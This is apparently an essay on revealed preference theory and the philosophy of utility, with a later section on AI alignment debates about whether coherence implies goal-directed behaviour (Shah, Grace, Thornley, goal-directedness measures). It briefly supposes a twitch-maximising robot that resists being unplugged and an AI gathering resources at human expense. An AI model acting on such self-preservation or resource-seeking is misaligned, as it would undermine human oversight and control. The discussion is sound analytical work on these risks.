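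Milton Friedman defended economists' unrealistic assumptions differently in his 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. His example was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, judged the angles exactly by eye and calculated instantly. Nobody thinks he does this. The formulas predict his shots because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximised their returns, and should judge the theory by its predictions.

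Friedman's argument about the billiard player is good as long as the player stays at the kind of table on which he learned. If the table sloped, a player who really used the formulas could allow for the slope, while one who relied on practice might miss until he adjusted. The decision theorist Peter Wakker, whom Dietrich and List quote, accepts the argument for predictions within a fixed and limited range, but notes that researchers usually want concepts they can also apply to unforeseen cases.

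Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: economists should test theories only against choices; theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. If they are right, economists do not need different theories for the calculating machine and the machine with the table.

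A better reason for ignoring people's mental processes is that they vary so much. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons too. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the choice-summary reading lets economists use one theory for all these agents, as long as their choices are consistent. This argument doesn't depend on Samuelson's doubts about measurement.

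However, functionalism shares this advantage with the choice-summary reading. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, such as motivating an agent to act, and not by what it is made of. As Beck notes, they can also attribute a preference to someone without knowing which process in her produces it.

### Choosing what one disprefers

Beck discusses Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Suppose Sam's utilities are 10 for eating avocado, 5 for eating nothing and 0 for eating wasabi, and she is 90% sure that the green paste is avocado. The spoonful has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she eats it and gets the outcome she ranks last.

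An observer who records that Sam prefers wasabi to nothing will expect her to eat more of it after she reads the label. When she refuses, she seems to violate the weak axiom, because she chose wasabi over nothing and then nothing over wasabi. She refused because the label changed her belief about what the paste was, while her ranking of the three outcomes stayed the same.

The observer can avoid this mistake by describing what Sam chose as "paste that she took for avocado". But this description includes a belief, and one spoonful doesn't show what Sam believed. Another diner might love wasabi, read the label and eat the same spoonful. We can infer the belief from the choice only if we already know the preference, and vice versa. Guala calls this a methodological circle and thinks that anyone who wants to define preferences by behaviour alone is trapped in it.

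Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need beliefs to describe people's options, but denies that they also need motives. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing an option. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the option, and it must include any feature that would affect her choice if she believed it was present in one case and absent in another. Sam's description should say that the paste tastes of avocado, because she would put down the spoon if she thought otherwise, but it can leave out the colour of the bowl. A preference is still a pattern in choices, but the choices are between options as the agent sees them.

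Beck objects that this only moves the motives into the descriptions. The taste matters and the bowl doesn't, obviously because Sam cares about taste. Other philosophers already recommend including whatever features an agent's preferences track, and Beck thinks Thoma's conditions pick out the same features without using the word "preference".

Beck is probably right about why the taste matters, but Thoma doesn't need that explanation to apply her conditions. An experimenter could change the label on the jar, then change the bowl, and see which change affected Sam's choice. The experimenter would need to know what Sam believed each time, but not what she liked. So Thoma's version of the definition is coherent.

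But it gives up much of what made the definition attractive, because lists of prices and purchases are no longer enough. The experimenter will probably find out what Sam believes by asking her. If he trusts her when she says the paste is avocado, it is hard to see why he should ignore her when she says she hates wasabi.

### Outcomes that nobody can choose between

In a game, what happens to each player depends on what the others do. Game theorists give each outcome a payoff for each player, usually a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Binmore wants to define payoffs by choices, so that one action has a higher payoff than another if the player chooses it when both are available. Lehtinen (2011) argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that choices within a game cannot define payoffs. In one of his examples, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then chooses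 how the game ends.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's choice | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 likes B best. But if she goes right, player 2 will choose C, which leaves her with nothing. If she goes left, player 2 will choose A, which gives her 2, so she goes left. An observer who inferred that she prefers A to B would have her preferences backwards. Player 2 never chooses between A and B, so his moves do not reveal how he ranks them either.

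Binmore answers that the payoffs come from choices outside the game. He applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose between Dove and Hawk without knowing what the other will do. Adam's payoff is 4 if only he chooses Hawk, 3 if both choose Dove, 2 if both choose Hawk, and 1 if only Eve chooses Hawk. Binmore puts 4 above 3 because Adam would choose Hawk if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove, and 2 above 1 because he would also choose Hawk if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. If Adam is consistent, he will then play Hawk whatever he expects Eve to do.

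Lehtinen agrees that Adam should play Hawk. If Eve plays Dove with probability p, Adam's expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 from Hawk and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 from Dove. But the conclusion that he should play Hawk follows from the payoffs together with the assumption that he is rational. Adam chooses without knowing Eve's move, so the choices Binmore uses to set the payoffs are not ones Adam makes in the game.

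Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what a player would choose if someone offered him the outcomes directly, but he denies that this lets us find out what the payoffs are. In some games, nobody could make the offer. Hausman's example is Darcy, who must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. His payoff is 3 if he proposes and she accepts, 2 if he doesn't propose, and 1 if he proposes and she refuses. He prefers being accepted to being refused, but only Elizabeth can choose between these outcomes. Letting Darcy decide for her would change the outcome, because he wants her to accept him by her own choice.

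Darcy's behaviour could still be evidence of his ranking. His expected payoff from proposing is 3p + 1(1 − p), where p is the probability that Elizabeth accepts, and this exceeds 2 when p is more than a half. If he became readier to propose as his hopes rose, we could reasonably conclude that he would rather be accepted than refused. But he would be choosing between proposing and staying silent, and we would need to know about his hopes to infer from this how he ranks her answers. The example refutes the view that preferring one outcome to another is simply a disposition to choose it over the other, but we can still learn about preferences from choices.

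### Can a pattern explain one of its own instances?

Suppose a diner orders falafel, and someone explains that she prefers it to kebab. On the choice-summary reading, this seems only to repeat that she chose it. Defenders of that reading can answer that a preference covers many choices, so we learn that tonight's order fits a general pattern and that she didn't, for example, point to the wrong line on the menu.

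Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops a more general answer. She separates the complaint about circularity from the complaint that preferences defined by choices cannot be causes, and argues that both assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends a unificationist view, on which we explain facts by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns. The formula for the café customer does this on a small scale, since it covers both weeks' purchases and predicts what the customer will buy at other prices.

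This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. But it doesn't make preferences causes, and economists often want to know what would happen if preferences changed. Vredenburgh and others have suggested that preferences defined by choices could count as causes on an interventionist account. On this account, X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention that changes X and affects Y only through X.

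Beck tests this suggestion on someone who chooses coffee over tea and also chooses a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, as the Independence axiom requires. If her preference for coffee is just her choice of coffee, and this choice causes her choice between the coin tosses, then changing the first choice alone should change the second. Suppose someone knocks her arm so that her hand lands on the tea. This doesn't affect whatever made her want coffee, so she will still pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to intervene on whatever in her produces them, rather than on a choice.

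Beck's argument succeeds against the idea that choices play the causal role of preferences. A defender could instead claim that circumstances cause choices, which nobody disputes. When the price of coffee falls, a customer buys more of it, and we can state this without mentioning anything inside her except perhaps her belief about the price.

But claims about preferences do not always translate so easily. In an example from Guala that Beck also uses, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute, and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Even if Tony has never contributed before, his regret is evidence that he would if he thought others would. This is easy to understand if his preference is a state that we can learn about from his regret. Someone who defines preferences by choices could learn from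 experience that people who express regret often contribute later, but she would have to treat this as a bare correlation.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List think economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists see the trail of vapour it leaves in a cloud chamber, and their best theories of matter include electrons. Dietrich and List argue that in a normal science, we should provisionally accept that something exists if our best theories are committed to it and we have no independent reason to doubt those theories. Our best theories of economic decisions include relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Economics is a normal science, so we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

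This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that preferences cannot be real because nobody can observe them. It is a weaker argument against the choice-summary reading, because a pattern in someone's choices can also supply the ranking that a theory needs. Dietrich and List recognise this in the simplest case, where an agent's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk. Exactly one ranking then fits the choices, and whether the ranking is anything more than the choices looks like a purely metaphysical question.

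They think the difference matters in cases such as Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. He has chosen medium over small and then small over medium, so he violates the weak axiom if we describe the options only by size. Perhaps he ranks apples partly by what else is on the plate, likes large apples but follows a rule of politeness, or wants his host's approval. All of these explanations fit his choices.

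Gul and Pesendorfer could accept much of this. Even by their standard, an explanation that predicts the guest would take the large apple when nobody was watching differs from one that doesn't. They disagree with Dietrich and List only about explanations that predict the same choice in every possible situation. Dietrich and List say that such explanations may still describe different thought processes, which the guest could report if we asked him. They see no reason for economists to reject such reports permanently, since other sciences have often found new kinds of evidence.

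Even if the argument succeeds, it supports explaining choices by preferences, not by a quantity of utility. Dietrich and List note that many von Neumann–Morgenstern functions fit the same person's choices, and that most economists think it meaningless to ask which one is right. Their argument therefore fits better with reading utility functions as summaries of preferences than as causes of them.

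Dietrich and List also reject the radical view that economists should replace mental states with brain processes. They accept that physical facts determine mental facts, but deny that the physical explanation is always the best one. When a program crashes, for example, we look for an error in the software before we trace the electrons in the processor. Similarly, if a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food there. We can also predict that it will go to the living room if it smells food there instead. An account of every nerve signal from the cat's nose to its legs would be far harder to give, and we would have to work much of it out again for the living room.

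Gul and Pesendorfer often treat "mental" and "neural" as the same thing. Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer argued for a "mindless" economics when their case supported only a "brainless" one. Dietrich and List would still use brain data to decide between rival accounts of what someone wants. Their argument is about which explanations are useful, so it allows that something in the brain may correspond closely to a preference.

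### How detailed are preferences?

Thoma objects that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be the mental states that people ordinarily cite to explain choices. Someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Since the description of an option has to include whatever matters to her, a decision theorist must distinguish "coffee on a day with no meeting" from "coffee before an important meeting", and do the same for tea. But on Monday she probably just wanted a coffee and didn't think about meetings.

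Thoma concludes that we should treat the economist's detailed preferences as summaries of choices, and use them to work out simpler desires, such as a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. On her view, these desires, unlike the preferences, are real mental states that explain what the woman drinks.

Beck replies that a preference could be whatever process in the woman makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if most of that process is idle on a Monday. It needn't be a conscious thought or an everyday desire. Thoma anticipates this reply and answers that we gain nothing by calling the whole process a "preference" and then saying that she chose coffee because she preferred it.

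Beck concedes that this explains the choice of a single cup rather poorly, but thinks that preferences explain large sets of choices better. Suppose an economist has watched the woman only on quiet days, and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. His function fits all his data, but it is wrong as a description of what produces her choices, because that process responds to meetings. We can therefore learn something about causes from utility and belief functions by using them to rule out processes that couldn't produce the whole set of choices.

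The example is less damaging to Thoma than Beck suggests. Thoma's definition covers choices an agent would make as well as those she has made, and the woman would choose tea before a meeting, so Thoma can also say that the economist's function is wrong. But what the woman would do on Tuesday must depend partly on what she is like on Monday. Once the definition includes hypothetical choices, it is natural to ask what about her makes claims about those choices true.

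### Dispositions and interpretations

Guala identifies preferences with belief-dependent dispositions, which he compares to the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar, and chemists can explain what makes it dissolve. The causes of a disposition can vary even within one person. After getting food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza, Tony refuses pepperoni on three occasions. The first time he feels sick at the thought of it, the second time he remembers the food poisoning and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct to say that Tony had the same preference each time.

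Guala's reason for denying that preferences are always mental is that some agents are not individual people. Suppose a hiring committee has three members who rank the candidates as follows:

- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

If a three-member committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith can beat Jones, Jones can beat Brown and Brown can beat Smith, each by two votes to one. A car buyer's choices can form the same kind of cycle if she compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and in each pair picks the car that wins on more counts. Her cycle results from a shortcut she uses to save mental effort, while the committee's results from its voting rules, even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. A psychologist might be able to help the car buyer, but helping the committee would require changing the rules.

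A functionalist could reply that the committee has mental states too, if its states play the right roles. Guala thinks this makes "mental" too broad to be useful, since no single science explains the preferences of people, committees, robots and hermit crabs. This part of his dispute with Dietrich and List is largely about where psychology ends. All three agree that preferences are real and help to cause choices.

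Citing a disposition explains little about a choice. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. But knowing that a vase is fragile still lets us predict what will happen if we drop it. Similarly, we can use Tony's preferences to predict that he would change restaurants if his favourite pizza cost five dollars more, even if we don't know how the price would change his mind.

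The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett hold, roughly, that an agent's beliefs and preferences are those in the best overall interpretation of her behaviour. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Lewis describes decision theory as a systematic account of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice". These platitudes limit what can count as a good interpretation. Davidson adds a principle of charity, under which interpreters should treat people as largely reasonable. This is why Dietrich and List think that calling Sen's dinner guest irrational would be a bad explanation of his behaviour.

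This approach partly resolves the circle between beliefs and preferences. The interpreter can look for the combination of the two that makes the best sense of everything Sam does, so she doesn't have to establish either one first. A single spoonful of wasabi fits several combinations. If Sam then grimaces, reaches for the water and asks who put wasabi in the avocado bowl, it is hard to believe that she knowingly chose her favourite paste. But the interpreter is relying on a grimace, a question and an assumption that Sam is reasonable, so she isn't reading preferences off choices alone.

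Interpretationists can also hold that preferences cause choices. Davidson argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions, and Lewis identified mental states by their causal roles. Dennett was more cautious about expecting a separate inner state for each belief or desire we attribute. On his view, we might be right to say that the cat went to the kitchen because it wanted food, even if nobody could find a single part of its brain that was the desire.

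## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, what does the description tell us?

If we say a cat went to the kitchen because it wanted food, we rule out some behaviour, such as walking past a full bowl. Saying that the cat maximises some utility function rules out much less. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that it maximises. If he is right, knowing that such a function exists tells us nothing about the agent's behaviour.

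### Shah's construction

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. A history is the full sequence of what the agent has observed and done. Take any policy that picks one definite action each time, and define a utility function on histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy takes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets utility 1 however the world responds. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy has a higher expected utility, and a policy with any chance of departing from the original has a lower one. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent believes or how it chooses.

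Shah's best-known example is a robot that always twitches. Each second it can either twitch or keep still, so there are eight possible sequences of actions over three seconds. The robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to "twitch, twitch, twitch" and 0 to the other seven.

The robot in the example twitches until the power fails, and its history still has utility 1 because every action up to then was the one its utility function specifies. A robot that maximised the number of its twitches would instead have a reason to stop anyone who tried to unplug it.

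It matters that U is all or nothing, so a single wrong action loses all the utility. Suppose the function instead gave a point for each correct twitch, and the robot had enough battery for ten more. If the robot could skip one twitch to plug itself in and then twitch a hundred more times, twitching until the battery died would no longer be the best policy.

Suppose a robot twitches at random. We can write a utility function that it maximises by assigning 1 to every history made up of actions it might take and 0 to every other history. A robot that takes the same actions in different proportions also maximises this function, so we can't infer from the function how likely each action is.

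Shah's construction shows that every policy maximises some utility function on histories if we put no restrictions on the function. But a particular utility function can still be informative. For example, if we know that a program maximises its chance of winning at chess, we can rule out most of the moves open to it. The construction leaves open whether the twitching robot has preferences, because we would have built U in the same way for a robot with a rich inner life. Nobody could have used U to predict the first twitch, because we have to know the policy before we can write U down. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* therefore calls U as bad a theory of the robot as "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it" is of anything.

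Shah was objecting to the argument that a superintelligent system would satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so it would maximise expected utility, and so it would pursue goals and might gather resources at our expense. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility, but it doesn't pursue any goal. The argument therefore needs another premise to show that a system will be goal-directed, meaning that it organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome.

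### When do two outcomes count as different?

Psychologists report that many people violate expected utility theory, which is consistent with every policy maximising some utility function. In the Allais puzzle, for example, many people make choices that don't maximise expected utility, whatever utilities we assign to the sums of money. A utility function over whole histories can still fit those choices, because it can assign 1 to the history in which people make exactly them and 0 to every other history.

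The two results are compatible because the psychologists decided in advance to count only the money as an outcome. They made a real discovery, since people could have chosen otherwise.

The same issue arises with the trader who sells an agent a series of swaps until she is back where she started with less money. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She too is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. She looks irrational only if we leave the trip out of the outcome.

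Another version of Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest shows how hard it is to avoid such decisions. If one apple is left in the basket, the guest takes nothing. If there are two, he takes one. Write x for taking nothing, y for taking the first apple and z for taking the other, and let C(S) be what he chooses from the set S:

C({x, y}) = {x}, but C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

A person who leaves the last apple in a bowl because he thinks taking it is rude, but would take that same apple if there were another, violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

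We can make the guest's choices consistent by distinguishing "taking the last apple" from "taking an apple and leaving one". But if we may draw any distinction we like, we can make anyone's choices consistent, as in Shah's construction. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness is a reason to prefer leaving the last apple, so Broome's rule allows the distinction and the guest's choices count as consistent.

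Broome's rule has consequences that some people reject. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days, and she doesn't consider it incoherent. Under Broome's rule, if the day gives no reason to value the balls differently, a red ball on Tuesday is the same outcome as a red ball on Wednesday, so the creature's preferences conflict.

The rule restores content to the theory, but whoever applies it must judge which preferences are reasonable, and no record of choices can settle that. Someone who thinks preferences are real states can instead find out what the guest cares about, perhaps by asking him. If a utility function only summarises choices, it is hard to see what besides convenience could justify one description of the options over another.

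Finer descriptions also make a theory harder to test. No host can offer the guest a choice between taking the last apple and taking the same apple while another remains. The more such distinctions we draw, the more of his supposed preferences are between options that nobody could offer him together.

### Which utility functions should we allow?

One remedy is to let utility depend only on outcomes of a specified kind, not on how the agent behaved. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then two of its four deterministic policies, always going left and always going right, maximise utility only if the mouse is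 indifferent to getting the cheese.

| Policy | Chance of cheese | When the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 100% | u(cheese) ≥ u(no cheese) |
| Away from the cheese | 0% | u(cheese) ≤ u(no cheese) |
| Always left | 50% | only if the two are equal |
| Always right | 50% | only if the two are equal |

A mouse that always goes left can now maximise utility only if it is indifferent to cheese, in which case any other behaviour would maximise its utility too. If we also assume that the mouse isn't indifferent, we can rule out two of the four policies.

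But restricting utility in this way adds an assumption about what the agent cares about that isn't in the axioms. A person who keeps a promise when breaking it would lead to the same result cares about more than results. The restriction also has no effect if the outcome includes a record of the behaviour. If a camera films the mouse, the final state of the world includes a film of which way it went, so a utility function that depends only on the final state can still reward going left.

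Another proposal is to consider what the agent would do in situations we haven't observed. If we have seen the mouse only once, going left towards cheese on the left, we can't tell whether it seeks cheese or always goes left. We could tell if we knew what it would do with the cheese on the right. This doesn't defeat Shah's construction, because a policy already covers every situation and U fits the whole policy. But it can show that someone has committed to a particular function too early. For example, someone who has watched the robot for an hour and thinks it maximises its twitches must predict that it will defend its plug, and an experimenter can test this by reaching for the plug.

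Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could also write one that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest expected U. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed on this definition.

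Asking what one would do to win is usually a better way to predict a chess program's next move than working through its source code by hand, because it is much quicker. Fernandez counts this saving of time and effort as a related sense in which one model can be more efficient than another.

Efficiency measured by effort saved depends on what the observer knows and can calculate, and efficiency measured by program length depends on the programming language. Fernandez points out that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the system. This limit is reassuring if a system's behaviour takes a million lines to predict, but if a robot's behaviour takes one line, the fixed amount could be larger than the difference we wanted to measure.

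Shah replied to Fernandez that the proposal proves too much if we use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't fear that it will take over the world. The reply works if the best model is the most efficient one for a particular observer, but less well if it is the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what a laptop's owner knows. Another commenter added that a mouse is surely goal-directed and isn't dangerous either, so the danger must depend on how strongly a system optimises. Also, to find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a new system, we would first have to work out much of what the system does, which is what we wanted the model for.

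### Is there pressure to become a maximiser?

Even if the axioms permit any behaviour, they might make some kinds more likely. Grace accepts that any sequence of actions could be coherent, but thinks that this leaves open which sequences we should expect. She also argues that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has. If its behaviour conflicts with them, the agent or its makers may have reasons to remove the conflict, and more coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over it, even though an observer could invent a utility function that everything it does would maximise.

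Her example is Assistant-Bot, a program that manages someone's gym membership. It buys a basic membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If Assistant-Bot values agreeing to things for its own sake, it has done well. But if it prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and so has a reason to change.

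Grace imagines two parked cars to show that inner conflict can be real even when behaviour doesn't reveal it. The couple in the first car are enjoying sitting there. The couple in the second can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace guesses that agents that correct their incoherence will usually end up close to where they began, only less wasteful. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more probably settle on twelve than come to want some exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. If so, the process should produce more goal-directed agents and very few twitching robots. She adds that the pressure towards coherence may be weak, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made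 humans coherent, and that it may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished having weak goals, which means being drawn towards some outcomes some of the time, from pursuing goals consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals could have reason to become one with strong goals. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals.

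Richard Ngo, another commenter on Grace's essay, objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. If we define an agent's utilities by its behaviour, every agent qualifies. Grace appeals to inner preferences instead, but she suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference because it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour.

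Ngo compares utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people have something similar, since enough damage kills us. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems would be very welcome if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but worried that engineers who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would find it harder to understand what a healthy liver is like.

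This is a strong objection to treating expected utility as a description of an agent's parts, and so to a causal reading that rests only on the theory. It is weaker against Grace's modest claim that conflicts inside an agent can give it reasons to change. The couple in the second car disagree whether or not anyone can define a utility function for the car. But we understand that example because we already know what it is for two people to want different things. For an artificial system, someone would have to find out what corresponds to the couple.

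The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* refers to a large family of "coherence theorems". Writers on AI often take these to show that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

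Thornley doubts the assumption of completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such a gap can lose out. Suppose she can take the egg with a dollar, or decline and then choose between the egg alone and the album. She may decline, because she doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone, because she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She ends up a dollar worse off than if she had accepted the first offer. Thornley shows that she can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she takes the album after declining the egg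 with a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

A commenter replied that Thornley's post needed a stronger case against completeness and against other arguments for the same conclusion. The dispute is partly about which results count as "coherence theorems". But Thornley's policy is a counterexample to the claim that only complete preferences are safe from this kind of loss, and it limits what Grace's argument can establish.

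Suppose, as in the egg and album example, that Assistant-Bot has a preferential gap between the $5 basic membership and the $7 upgrade, and another between the upgrade and the $6 evening deal, but prefers the basic membership to the evening deal. If it had traded the basic membership for the upgrade, Thornley's policy would make it refuse the evening deal, because it had already given up something it preferred. It would stop wasting money without deciding what morning classes are worth. So pressure to avoid waste need not lead to a single scale of value. It may do so in practice, since an agent with a single scale doesn't have to remember what it has turned down, and people who train a system by scoring its results may prefer one with definite answers. These are claims about particular agents and how people make them, and they need evidence.

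Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, while Shah's U represents any agent. Both are right, because U describes what Assistant-Bot does and ranks whole histories, while Thornley is talking about how Assistant-Bot ranks the memberships. Assistant-Bot doesn't rank some pairs of memberships against each other.

### Measuring goal-directedness

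Fernandez's test sorts systems into two groups, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent by comparing how well its behaviour fits a collection of goals with how well it fits a collection of rules that map inputs directly to outputs. The result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how probable she thinks each is beforehand. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo included a network that played well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" describes this network far more briefly than its weights do, but the network chooses moves without looking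 ahead, so a good fit to a goal doesn't show that a system works by comparing possible futures.

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict an agent by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

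The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In each one, s is what the agent observes, d is what it does and n is the number of actions open to it. E averages over the situations and actions that arise when the agent follows π. A standard way to score a prediction's accuracy is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual action, so the bracket contains the model's score minus the score for random guessing.

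The models π′ represent agents that optimise U with different degrees of competence. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. Entropy measures randomness, hence the name. When there is only one decision, these models choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the model acts at random. As β grows, it is more likely to choose the best action.

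Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Using natural logarithms:

1. The model's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
2. Random guessing between two directions scores log ½ ≈ −0.69.
3. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

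A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because U predicts its movements just as well with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that scores in such cases could be given a minus sign. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, since knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict the mouse's movements. Doubling every utility changes none of these scores, because halving β gives the same models.

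MEG also requires limits on what U can depend on. If U could depend on the mouse's own movements, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 too. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, which is Shah's construction again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They choose target variables, such as where the cheese ends up, that exclude the actions. They also prove that an agent scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect.

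They tried the measure in a small simulated world where an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they made the agent choose wrong actions more often, its score fell towards 0. They then kept the agent optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. Its score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

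### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their cases concern agents that can't affect whether they succeed. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as any other, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that the measure doesn't distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence that behaviour provides about a goal, and MEG is 0 in both cases. A mouse that can't get cheese might or might not want it, and we can't tell which from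 its wandering, so 0 is the right score.

Their objection about the description of goals is harder to meet. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Does it want to eat the cheese now or save it for later? We can always add another condition to a description of the goal, and the mouse's behaviour in the grid would often fit both versions. We could answer some of these questions by changing the grid, for example by offering the mouse a different food. But no experiment can vary everything, so somebody has to decide which differences to look for, as in Broome's question about outcomes.

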